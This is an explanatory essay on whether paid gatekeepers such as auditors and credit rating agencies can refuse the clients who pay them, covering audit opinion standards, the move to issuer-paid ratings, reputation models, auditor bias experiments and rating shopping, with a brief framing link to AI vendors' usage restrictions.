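# Auditors, credit rating agencies and AI vendors: whether a seller can refuse the customer who pays it

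## What auditors and rating agencies sell, and who pays them

An auditor is an accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether outsiders can rely on them. A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors, lenders and regulators use these opinions, but the company under examination usually hires and pays the examiner. In the ratings business this arrangement is called "issuer pays", because the company or town that issues the bonds pays for the rating. Legal scholars call auditors and rating agencies gatekeepers, meaning private firms that can block misconduct by withholding an approval that others rely on. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to make a comparable promise that their products will refuse some requests from paying customers.

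### The audit opinion

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to file audited accounts every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies, sets the standards for the auditor's report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor may give an unqualified, or "clean", opinion after concluding that the statements as a whole present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. A clean opinion does not mean that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. It also does not guarantee that there is no fraud, since the auditor tests samples of the evidence and offers only "reasonable assurance".

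An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has three formal alternatives, which the PCAOB's *AS 3105* defines.

- In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a stated problem. If a company has left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet, for example, the auditor names the omission and, where practicable, gives its effect on debt and earnings in dollars.
- In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole do not present the company's finances fairly. The standard's sample case is a company that carries its property at appraised values instead of cost and leaves out deferred taxes.
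- In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion at all, usually for want of evidence. A company that never counted its inventory might receive one.

Much of the standard concerns wording, and the details suggest where its drafters expected auditors to be too lenient. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because phrases such as "subject to" are not forceful enough. An auditor who has found material errors must give a qualified or adverse opinion, not a disclaimer. If the client has imposed restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

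Auditors can also warn of substantial doubt about a company's ability to continue as a going concern, which means roughly that it may not survive the coming year. An auditor can give this warning along with a clean opinion, since a failing company's accounts may be accurate. *Auditor Reporting COVID-19 Considerations* (2020), guidance from the Center for Audit Quality, a US audit industry body, describes a milder option for cases where managers have disclosed the doubt and have a credible plan to deal with it. The auditor may still add a paragraph that draws readers' attention to the disclosure. American auditors of public companies have rarely used such paragraphs.

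An auditor's last resort is to resign. A listed US company must then report the change of auditor and any recent disagreements over accounting, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's report. Outsiders may still learn much less from a resignation than from an adverse opinion.

Most refusals never reach the public. The SEC does not generally accept annual accounts that carry an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the auditor and the managers both have good reason to settle before publication. When the auditor objects and the managers change the figures, the published opinion is clean. An investor reading it cannot tell whether the auditor insisted on changes, gave way, or found nothing to object to.

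Before Congress changed the rules in 2002, a company's board of directors formally chose the auditor, and shareholders often voted to ratify the choice. In practice, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, whose figures the auditor was checking, usually picked the firm, negotiated the fee and decided whether to keep it on. They could also buy tax and consulting work from the same firm, as the energy company Enron did from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before it collapsed in 2001.

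### The credit rating

A credit rating expresses a judgment about repayment in a few letters. The SEC (1977), in a staff report on the rating agencies and New York City's debt, set out the scales of the two largest agencies. Moody's grades bonds from Aaa down to C, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) from AAA down to D, which stands for default. Both have since added finer steps. The top four grades, down to Moody's Baa and S&P's BBB, are called "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative. Choosing between grades requires judgment. At the time of the report, S&P gave a city an A if it saw one weakness in the local economy, debts, budget or management, and a BBB if it saw several, or a single very substantial one. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, notes that S&P describes a AAA bond as able to withstand a downturn on the scale of the Great Depression.

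A better grade lets the issuer borrow at a lower rate of interest. The SEC's staff found that ratings also determined whether institutions such as savings banks could buy a bond, and whether they had to sell bonds they already held. Institutions own most of the market. By Mandel's figures, US households directly held less than 7% of about $14 trillion in corporate bonds in 2019, and life insurers, mutual funds and foreign investors held much of the rest. Mandel, who defends the issuer-pays model, points out that ratings therefore have two uses. A fund manager uses them to judge a bond, and savers and regulators use them to judge the fund manager, who has an incentive to understate the portfolio's risk.

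Many funds write ratings into their investment rules. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* reports that the share of bond funds doing so in Europe rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. A bond whose rating falls below a threshold can lose a whole class of buyers, whatever those buyers think of the bond. Where the law sets the threshold, the rating has value because rules require or reward it, whether or not anyone believes it. Scholars call this a regulatory licence.

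The top grade matters most in structured finance, the business of pooling loans and selling claims on the pool in layers. The basic product is the mortgage-backed security, whose payments come from a pool of perhaps thousands of home loans (Lynch 2009, *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*). The layers, called tranches, bear losses in a fixed order. For example, a seller might divide a $100 million pool of mortgages into a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million.

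| Losses on the pool | Bottom tranche ($5m) loses | Middle tranche ($15m) loses | Senior tranche ($80m) loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | $3m | nothing | nothing |
| $12m | $5m | $7m | nothing |
| $25m | $5m | $15m | $5m |

Senior holders lose nothing until losses pass $20 million, a fifth of the pool. If an agency thinks losses that large are almost impossible, it can rate the senior tranche AAA even if every loan in the pool is risky. The seller wants the senior tranche to be as large as possible because buyers accept the lowest interest on it. If the agency accepts a cushion of 15% instead of 20%, the seller can market another $5 million of the same mortgages as top grade. The agency's standard therefore affects how the pool is divided, and a small concession is worth real money to the firm that pays its fee. Sellers also pooled tranches from as many as 200 such securities and divided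 the new pool into tranches. Agencies downgraded these products in huge numbers in 2007 and 2008.

### From subscribers to issuers

For about sixty years after John Moody began publishing bond grades in 1909, the rating agencies made their money mainly by selling manuals and reports to investors, rather than by charging issuers. The business was small. Moody's employed no more than four people at any time between 1920 and 1935, according to a 1974 study cited in Smith and Wright's archival history of the industry, *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021).

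According to Smith and Wright, the move to charging issuers happened in steps from 1968 to 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) puts S&P's switch in 1974, four years after Moody's. The dates are consistent because S&P was charging towns by 1970 but began charging companies only in 1974.

Testimony to the New Jersey Tax Policy Committee, from a hearing held around the end of 1970, describes the change from the payer's side. Arthur Mohor, finance director of the township of East Brunswick, read out a telegram S&P had sent him that July, saying it would "no longer rate municipal bonds on a voluntary basis, but only for a fee". Since the township had not asked for a rating, S&P would treat its new bonds and all its existing ones as unrated. Moody's charged from $600 for places with fewer than 50,000 people to $1,350 for those with more than a million.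 For a small town's $600,000 bond issue, the minimum fee came to a tenth of one percent. The proportion was about the same in 2011, when Treasury & Risk's *Major Credit Raters Still Dominate* put the price of rating a $500 million corporate bond at $497,500, though that covered ratings from both agencies.

Historians and economists have offered several reasons for the switch. The best known is that photocopiers let investors cheaply copy a friend's or a library's manual, which gave the agencies reason to fear losing subscribers. Charging issuers instead allowed the agencies to give the grades away. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing.

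Another account traces issuers' fees to the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in June 1970, but the fees began earlier. Mohor testified that S&P had been asking New Jersey towns for fees since the previous year, and Moody's municipal fees took effect on May 15, 1970. The bankruptcy may have helped Moody's extend its charges to companies that October. A division of Moody's had rated the railroad's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy, and on this account the shock made investors more wary of default and issuers more willing to pay to have their soundness certified.

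Cost was probably one reason the agencies began charging issuers. At congressional hearings in 1967 and 1968, municipal officials complained that the agencies had too few staff and computers, and the agencies had to rebut an accusation that analysts spent only ninety minutes on each rating. Fees from issuers helped pay for the hiring that followed. Smith and Wright report that S&P employed 800 analysts and Moody's 560 by 1995.

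The agencies may also have realized that issuers had little choice. Federal bank regulators had tied banks' bond purchases to published ratings since 1936, so a town without an acceptable grade risked losing buyers. The telegram to East Brunswick, which threatened to strip the rating from bonds already sold, supports this explanation better than any other. The agencies may well have acted for all of these reasons. In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities brokers must hold to grades from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, although some of its own staff thought the ratings too unreliable to endorse. The rule came too late to have caused the switch, but it strengthened the position of agencies that issuers were now paying.

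White (2009) told the US Senate that three smaller American NRSROs still charged investors. But once the large agencies charged issuers, an issuer could avoid a bad rating by not paying for one. Jack Rosenthal, a bond salesman, told the New Jersey committee that banks would buy a town's bonds if they were unrated, but would not buy bonds that Moody's had rated Ba, one step below investment grade, unless the town was local. A town that expected a Ba was therefore better off not paying the $600 fee for a rating.

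### Paid-for refusal

Paid-for refusal means a seller's willingness to say no to the customer who pays it, where that willingness is part of what makes the product valuable. The New Jersey hearing includes an example from a third trade, law. Towns paid a New York law firm half of one percent of each bond issue, and Mohor said the fee was really for the lawyer's opinion that the bonds were valid. A committee member observed that a town could not sell its bonds without that opinion. The firm could charge that much because investors believed the lawyer would refuse to sign an opinion for a defective issue.

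Turning away a customer is different from refusing a favorable opinion to a client who is paying for an audit. An audit firm that rejects a risky applicant gives up a possible fee, but it has sold nothing and no investor is relying on its verdict. Resigning during an audit is closer to refusing a paying client, because the firm gives up income it was already earning and outsiders may take its departure as a warning.

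Ordinary quality control also differs from paid-for refusal, in which the seller says no to a payer who wants a yes. When a manufacturer scraps a cracked brake disc, the buyer is glad. A company with honest accounts benefits from a general belief that auditors are strict, because that belief lowers its borrowing costs, but the same company may press its own auditor to be lenient about this year's figures.

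AI vendors set usage restrictions, which limit what a buyer may do with a system. A vendor can write them into the contract, publish them as policy, or train the model to decline certain requests. Some of this is only choosing customers, as when a company will not sell in a particular country, and some is quality control, as when it corrects a model that gives wrong answers. The harder case is a vendor that sells a system to a buyer and promises to refuse some of that buyer's requests, including ones the buyer thinks important and could pay another vendor to fulfill. In 2026 a promise of this kind brought the AI company Anthropic into open dispute with the US Department of War. Can a vendor be relied on to keep such a promise to a customer whose business it wants?

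## The view that reputation makes refusal profitable

A paid judge may refuse a customer because refusing can be more profitable. An audit firm has many clients, and each pays for a name that investors trust. O'Reilly's *The New, Post-Reputation Wall Street* describes the client as renting its auditor's reputation. The auditor can charge up to what its name saves the client in borrowing costs. If investors learn that the firm approved accounts it should have rejected, the name loses its value to every client. On this view, no single client is worth risking the firm's reputational capital, which is the future profit it earns because outsiders believe it.

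### Easterbrook's argument in DiLeo

The best-known statement of this view comes from Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990). Continental Illinois Bank got into trouble in the early 1980s when risky loans went bad, and taxpayers spent about $2 billion to rescue it. Rocco and Louise DiLeo, who had bought the bank's securities, sued its auditor, Ernst & Whinney, for fraud. They alleged that the auditor approved the accounts despite knowing that borrowers would probably never repay a substantial part of the loans. Their complaint did not identify any loan that the auditor should have caught, and the court upheld its dismissal.

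*The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability* (Pritchard, 2005) quotes Easterbrook calling a reputation for honesty an accountant's "greatest asset". He reasoned that two years of audit fees "could not approach the losses" the firm would suffer if people came to think it would hide a client's fraud. He concluded that it would have been irrational for the partners to join in any fraud, because they shared none of the gain and bore a large part of the loss.

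The argument mattered in court, because investors who sue an auditor for securities fraud must allege facts that point to intent. Journal of Accountancy's *Securities Law Liability* (1998) reports a later New York case against the same firm, by then called Ernst & Young. Judge Kram declined to infer intent from the fee alone, reasoning that condoning a client's fraud to keep an ordinary fee would be "economically irrational". Kram acknowledged that other judges had accepted professional fees as a sufficient motive.

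Some accountants make the same argument about themselves. Philip Laskawy, a retired global chairman of Ernst & Young, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation was too important.

### When refusing pays

The claim comes down to a comparison of three quantities. Let G be the profit a firm gains by pleasing the client, L the other profit it would lose if outsiders found out, and p the chance that they find out. A firm that cares only about money should refuse when

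G < p × L

Suppose a client is worth $50 million to an audit firm, and the firm would put $2 billion of other profit at stake by giving way to it. Giving way is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 2.5%, which is $50 million divided by $2 billion. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $20 million and the firm gains by giving way. If it is 5%, the expected loss is $100 million and the firm should refuse. Refusing can therefore be more profitable even when exposure is unlikely.

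Real values for p are hard to find. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of detected misreporting, or 17%. If one fraud in four is detected, the overall chance of a charge is a little over 4%, and the firm in the example should refuse. If only one in ten is detected, the chance is 1.7%, and the firm should give in to the client. The true risk to a complicit auditor is probably higher, because many of the 533 auditors will have been innocent, and because a lawsuit or a newspaper can expose an auditor whom the SEC never charges. But the SEC was significantly less likely to charge the largest firms, which have the most profit at stake. Kedia and colleagues note that this may be because large firms do better audits.

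L is also uncertain, since exposure rarely destroys a firm. Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Pritchard cites a study by Hilary and Lennox which found that firms with clean reviews gained a net 3.5% in clients, while firms with adverse reviews lost 6.8%. This is decent evidence that clients care about an auditor's standing. But if exposure cost the firm in the example only 6.8% of its other profit, L would be $136 million and the threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 37%. Proof that a firm had knowingly approved false accounts would presumably do more damage than a poor review of its procedures, but what outsiders discover often doesn't prove this. When a company corrects its past accounts, Pritchard points out, outsiders struggle to tell whether the auditor was careless or managers deceived it, and the correction may even reflect a more diligent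 audit this year.

G can be larger than the one client's fees, because other clients notice strictness too. Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable* describes a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of 358 US audit firms over 13 years. For each serious flaw a firm reported in a client's internal controls, its growth in clients was 2.2% lower on average. If refusing the $50 million client also drove away $150 million of other business, the threshold in the example would be 10%. The reputation argument assumes that clients want a strict auditor because investors do. The study suggests that many clients prefer a lenient one, at least when the auditor might find flaws in their own controls.

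### Where the profit at stake comes from

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing future business is enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, no one enforces contracts, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers cannot check quality before they pay. But if a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and stops buying.

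Even this perfect flow of information does not keep sellers honest. Under ordinary competition the price falls to the cost of production, so a seller earns only a normal return by staying honest. It has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Buyers who want quality must therefore pay more than cost. Klein and Leffler call the extra a kind of "protection money".

How much extra depends on the interest rate. Let H be the extra profit an honest seller earns each year, C the profit from a single year of cheating, and r the interest rate. A stream of H every year for ever is worth H/r today, and C at the end of one year is worth C/(1 + r). Honesty pays when

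H/r > C/(1 + r)

At an interest rate of 5%, honesty is more profitable if cheating would earn the seller less than 21 times the yearly profit from honesty. A seller that earns an extra $1 million a year by being honest would cheat only for more than $21 million. Slow or patchy news of cheating makes it more attractive, so buyers would have to pay a larger premium to keep the seller honest.

New sellers will try to enter a market with such profits. In the model, they compete by spending money on things they cannot resell, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This spending uses up the surplus, but it also acts as collateral, because the firm loses the investment if buyers leave. The model implies that a client who bargains the audit fee down to cost also removes the auditor's reason to refuse.

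DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that the future profits an auditor expects from its other clients give it a reason not to cheat. Simunic and Stein (1986) lay out the reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, and part of it comes from a companion paper that DeAngelo also published in 1981. A new auditor spends extra time in the first year learning the client's business. Rival firms know that later audits will be cheaper, so they bid the first fee below cost and expect to recover the difference from later fees. The auditor loses that later surplus if the client leaves, so the client can threaten to leave. But the auditor earns a similar surplus on all its other clients, and could lose it if they learned that the auditor had cheated. DeAngelo treated this surplus as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and concluded that larger firms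 would be more independent.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect of size could be. Suppose every client is worth $1 million in future profit, and exposure would drive them all away. A firm with four clients that gives way to one of them risks $3 million to keep $1 million, so it should refuse only if the chance of exposure is above a third. For a firm with 400 clients, the threshold is about 0.25%.

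DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. Her bond mainly affects whether the auditor reports a breach. Simunic and Stein found the link between the bond and the chance of discovery very vague, and noted that no one had yet shown a significant learning curve for auditors. The second point seems less damaging, since other clients can be worth keeping for reasons unrelated to learning.

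If investors value the big firms' names, those firms should be able to charge more. The early evidence that Simunic and Stein reviewed was mixed. Across 397 American audits, the eight largest firms charged about the same as smaller ones, or perhaps slightly less. Australian data showed a premium, but it came largely from very small companies. In a study of 51 listed companies that switched between a large and a small auditor from 1973 to 1979, share prices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results are weak evidence against the theory, because researchers could observe only the total fee, not the amount of work behind it, and large firms may have had lower costs.

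### The defense of issuer pays

The usual defense of rating agencies relies on the same logic. Mandel argues that issuers will not pay for ratings that investors do not trust, and that the agencies know every credit boom ends in a recession or a crisis. Investigators will then go through the agencies' decisions and internal procedures. An agency that earns good profits in the boom has a strong incentive not to cut corners, because it wants to survive the inquiry.

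Mandel also describes two features that set ratings apart from audits. The agencies publish both their grades and their methods, so academics, journalists and traders can check their work. And most bond buyers want grades from more than one agency, so an issuer gains less by persuading a single agency to be generous. Mandel cites research finding that investors demand higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. An issuer that must pay more interest anyway has less reason to press for the better grade.

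This view is weakest on what counts as exposure. Mandel says that a downturn reveals how well ratings performed, but also that no one can judge an agency by how its ratings perform, because future events are too uncertain. Outsiders can judge only whether the agency followed its published method. If so, an agency could adopt a lenient method, follow it faithfully, and run little risk of the exposure that the formula requires.

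### Firms and partners

The main objection to the reputation view is that individual partners, rather than the firm, sign opinions. If the same invented audit firm had 1,000 partners who would share the $2 billion loss equally, its collapse would cost each of them $2 million. The partner in charge of the $50 million client would lose $1 million in pay if the client left.

| | Loss from refusing | Loss if exposed | Should refuse when the chance of exposure is above |
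|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Partner | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |

At a 10% chance of exposure, the firm's expected loss from approving the accounts is $200 million, four times what the client is worth. The partner's expected loss is $200,000, a fifth of what refusing would cost the partner. At any chance of exposure between 2.5% and 50%, the partner gains by approving accounts that the firm would want rejected.

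DeAngelo's argument about size does not remove this gap. A firm with ten times the profit and ten times the partners has ten times the bond, but each partner's share is still $2 million. Pritchard argues that as audits have grown more complex, staff spend more time on one client and may come to think their careers depend more on that client than on the firm's reputation. The lead partner on Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron appears to have had no other client.

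Easterbrook allowed that the people working on the Continental audits might have had different interests from the firm's, but answered that covering up a fraud would end "the most promising career". If exposure also cost the partner a career worth another $8 million, the total loss would be $10 million and the partner should refuse once the chance of exposure passed 10%. How much this deters partners in practice depends on whether exposure really ends careers. *Lost at sea*, an opinion column from the English accountants' institute, ICAEW, complains that firms often keep on people regulators find responsible and pay their fines.

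The same column says that accounting scandals can take a decade to reach a conclusion. A delay of that length is tolerable for the firm. At an interest rate of 8%, a loss of $2 billion in ten years' time is worth about $930 million today, which raises the firm's threshold from 2.5% to 5.4%. But a partner aged 58 may have retired long before then, and exposure can no longer damage his or her career. Klein and Leffler noticed the general problem that if everyone knows the date of a seller's last sale, no premium will keep the seller honest in that sale. Buyers will then refuse to pay for quality in the last period, which makes the period before it the last one that matters, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this unraveling. An audit firm has no fixed end date, but its partners usually know roughly when they will retire.

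Partners also used to have more to lose, because when audit firms were ordinary partnerships, a large enough judgment against the firm could reach every partner's personal wealth. This gave partners good reason to watch one another. The firms have since become limited liability partnerships, which generally protect partners' personal assets. Pritchard argues that this change has weakened partners' incentive to monitor one another.

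A defender of the reputation view can reply that the firm sets the partner's pay. If all 1,000 partners shared profits equally, losing the $50 million client would cost the lead partner only $50,000, while a collapse would cost that partner $2 million. The partner's threshold would then be 2.5%, the same as the firm's. The firm could also hold back part of each partner's pay for some years after an audit, or require a second partner with no stake in the client to approve the opinion. It has a strong reason to take such steps because a collapse would cost it $2 billion. But equal sharing also leaves partners with little reason to win or keep clients, so a firm that wants to grow may be reluctant to adopt it.

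Pritchard expects monitoring to be expensive and far from foolproof, because most shortcuts in an audit never cause any harm that anyone notices. Robert Prentice, whom Pritchard discusses, argues that psychological biases can lead auditors to risk the firm's reputation even when doing so makes no economic sense. Pritchard agrees that working closely with a client's managers distorts an auditor's judgment. A partner who sincerely believes that the accounts are acceptable will not refuse to approve them, however the firm arranges the pay.

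Still, some evidence suggests that auditors can resist their most important clients. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies finding that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the local office handling it. Fox School of Business' *Auditors More Likely to Resign from Influential Clients* describes research in which auditors were, on average, more likely to resign from clients with more influence over them. The resignations came more often from smaller offices, which the researchers thought were less able to run safeguards such as peer review. This fits the idea that internal checks let a larger office keep an important client without yielding to it. However, the research covers the years after Congress tightened the rules in 2002, so fear of regulators may explain part of the pattern.

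## The view that the paying client gets its way

The reputation argument assumes that auditors and rating agencies know when accounts or bonds are bad and choose whether to refuse them. Critics of client payment answer that refusal can fail in three ways. An auditor who depends on a client may honestly miss the problem. A rating agency may see the problem and give a low grade, but the issuer may publish a more generous grade from another agency. And during a boom, approving a bad bond may be more profitable than refusing it.

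### Bias the auditor does not notice

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) attributed bad audits more to ordinary psychology than to corruption. Bazerman and Loewenstein made the same case to the SEC in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*. They argued that people with a stake in how evidence is interpreted give too much weight to whatever supports the conclusion they want and discount the rest, usually without noticing. Both sides in a lawsuit tend to overrate their chances for this reason. Auditors want to please the managers who hired them and often know them socially, while the investors whom a lenient audit would hurt are strangers. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) added that self-interest works automatically, while acting on professional duty takes deliberate effort.

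The argument reached a wider audience in 2002 through "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", a Harvard Business Review article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore. *Paper's findings not new to profession*, in Accounting Today, reported the article's main result, that auditors who imagined a company had hired them were 30% more likely to accept its figures. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) later described in full what appears to be the same experiment.

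The researchers gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. In one, a chain of sporting goods stores sold 12,000 lifetime memberships at $70 each, promising discounts for years, and counted all $840,000 as income in the year of sale. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in it. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time and the investor's 21% of the time. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037) and amounts to about one extra approval in every twelve cases.

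This is a modest effect, but the pressure that produced it was very slight, and a real client can push much harder. No client had paid these auditors or was waiting for their answer, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also just come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. But they did not face a second partner's review or the risk of a lawsuit, either of which might restrain them at work. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict.

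Moore and colleagues then tested whether people believe the slanted answers they give. They put 112 people, mostly young adults, into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each side. Every adviser read the same information, gave the client an opinion of the company's value, and then sent the experimenters a private estimate. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser whose private estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. The bonus gave advisers a reason to estimate honestly in private, even if they had slanted the opinion they gave the client. Yet the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

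The advisers knew their role had affected their estimates, but they greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts explain only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups.

The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small fee with up to $10 more if the client chose to reward them. This made no significant difference to their private estimates. If the same is true of auditors, a flat fee would not make them impartial. But this is weak evidence that money is unimportant, because the experiment had only 56 advisers in six groups and the sums were small.

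A third experiment paid every adviser a flat $9 and varied how well adviser and client knew each other. Sellers' advisers again gave much higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients favored them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other advisers, though chance could explain that difference.

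These advisers were openly on one side, which an auditor is not supposed to be, so the gaps probably overstate the bias in a real audit. Some advisers may also have repeated their public position in private just to stay consistent. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent.

If the bias is real, it weakens the central claim of the reputation argument, because a larger loss from exposure deters an auditor only if the auditor thinks exposure is possible. The invented firm described earlier would put $2 billion at stake to keep a $50 million client. An auditor convinced that the accounts are sound might put the chance of exposure at 0.1%, which makes the expected loss only $2 million. The auditor would then approve the accounts even if the true chance were 10% and the expected loss were $200 million.

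### Publishing only the best rating

Even if every rating agency is honest and right on average, published ratings can be too high if an issuer can consult several agencies and publish only the rating it likes best. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a theory of rating inflation on this form of shopping.

Suppose each agency's rating equals the truth plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Call the errors of two agencies X and Y, where a positive error is a rating that is too generous. The issuer publishes the more generous rating, whose error is

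max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y is itself normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ√2, and the average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So |X − Y| averages 2σ/√π, and the published rating is too generous by half of that:

σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

With three agencies the expected inflation is 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ. It keeps growing with the number of agencies, but more and more slowly.

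Suppose the senior tranche of a $100 million pool of mortgages actually needs a cushion of 20%. Each agency estimates the cushion, and the seller uses the lowest estimate.

| Agencies consulted | Average cushion used if σ is 2 points | Average cushion used if σ is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 13.0% |

A seller who consults three agencies can market an extra $1.7 million of the pool as top grade when the agencies' estimates are close together, and an extra $5.1 million when the estimates are widely spread.

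Skreta and Veldkamp explain the timing of ratings inflation by the growing complexity of securities, which made honest agencies more likely to disagree and gave issuers more reason to shop for a better rating. Payment by issuers could not by itself explain a recent change. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet until shortly before the financial crisis agencies had raised ratings more often than they lowered them.

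No agency in the example has done anything wrong. Each agency's estimates, published and unpublished, are correct on average, and an investigator who went through its files would find sound work. The threat of losing its reputation has no effect because there is no misconduct to deter.

Investors could correct for the inflation if they knew how many agencies the issuer had consulted and how far the agencies' opinions usually differ. With three agencies, they would mark the published rating down by 0.85σ. But they seldom have this information. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledging that there was a lot of shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

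The calculation assumes independent errors, but agencies that use the same data and similar models will often make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the inflation is half as large. The inflation also shrinks if buyers insist on more than one rating, as Mandel says most bond buyers do. An issuer that consults three agencies and has to publish two ratings can drop only the least favorable, and the published pair is then too generous by 0.42σ on average. Companies have less room to shop among auditors, since they normally have one at a time and cannot change quietly.

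### Deliberate inflation in a boom

An agency may also knowingly issue a rating that is too high. Two models written after the crash of 2007 and 2008 show how a boom can make this profitable.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. As Bolton and colleagues describe the model, reputation can move in cycles, in which an agency earns trust through accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones. If this is right, an agency's excellent record does not assure investors that its current ratings are accurate.

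A calculation simpler than the model itself shows why the other income matters. Suppose an agency that inflates its ratings of complex deals has a 5% chance of being exposed. Exposure would cost it $2 billion in future profit on ordinary bonds, plus future profit on complex deals worth eight times what it can gain this year by inflating. If that gain is $20 million, the agency risks $2.16 billion, so its expected loss is $108 million and it should refuse. If the complex business then grows tenfold while the ordinary business stays the same, the gain rises to $200 million but the expected loss rises only to $180 million, so the agency should inflate.

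Bolton and colleagues bring investors into the picture. Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. Others are trusting and take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay depends little on the results. The agency announces a fee, privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer then decides whether to buy it. No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency collects its fee only if it proposes a good one. If an investment with a falsely good rating defaults, investors learn that the agency lied and ignore it from then on. The agency therefore tells the truth when

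fee < e × d × L

where e is the chance that an investment that looks bad to the agency really is bad, d is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and L is the future profit the agency would lose. This is the earlier rule G < p × L, with the chance of exposure p split into two parts.

The fee an issuer will pay for a good rating depends on how many investors are trusting. Imagine that 100 investors will each buy one unit of an unrated investment for $100,000, raising $10 million. If the agency gives everything a good rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing from it and won't buy at a higher price, but trusting investors will each buy two units at $120,000. With 50 trusting investors, the issuer raises $12 million, so it would pay up to $2 million for the rating. With 70, it raises $16.8 million and would pay up to $6.8 million. Suppose also that the agency's own assessment is almost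 always right and it has $40 million of future profit to lose.

| | Most the issuer would pay for a false good rating | Agency's expected loss from giving one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trusting investors, 10% of bad investments default | $2m | $4m | Honest |
| 70 trusting investors, 10% default | $6.8m | $4m | Inflated |
| 50 trusting investors, 3% default | $2m | $1.2m | Inflated |

A rating agency is more likely to be honest when investors are skeptical, bad investments fail quickly, and the agency expects plenty of future business. Booms tend to weaken the first two conditions at once, because investors have less reason to check when most investments are doing well, and fewer bad investments default. An honest agency also has to keep its fee below what it expects to lose by lying, because sophisticated investors can see that a higher fee would make lying profitable.

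Early in a boom, the prospect of future business can discourage an agency from inflating ratings. In a two-period version of the model, the agency inflates in the first period unless the second is worth at least 1/(e × d) times as much, where e is the reliability of the agency's assessment and d is the share of bad investments that default. If one bad investment in ten defaults and the assessment is reliable, the second period has to be worth about ten times the first. That is more plausible at the start of a boom than near its end, when the best years for fees may be over. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro likewise argue that the value of a reputation varies with fee income, default rates and competition for analysts.

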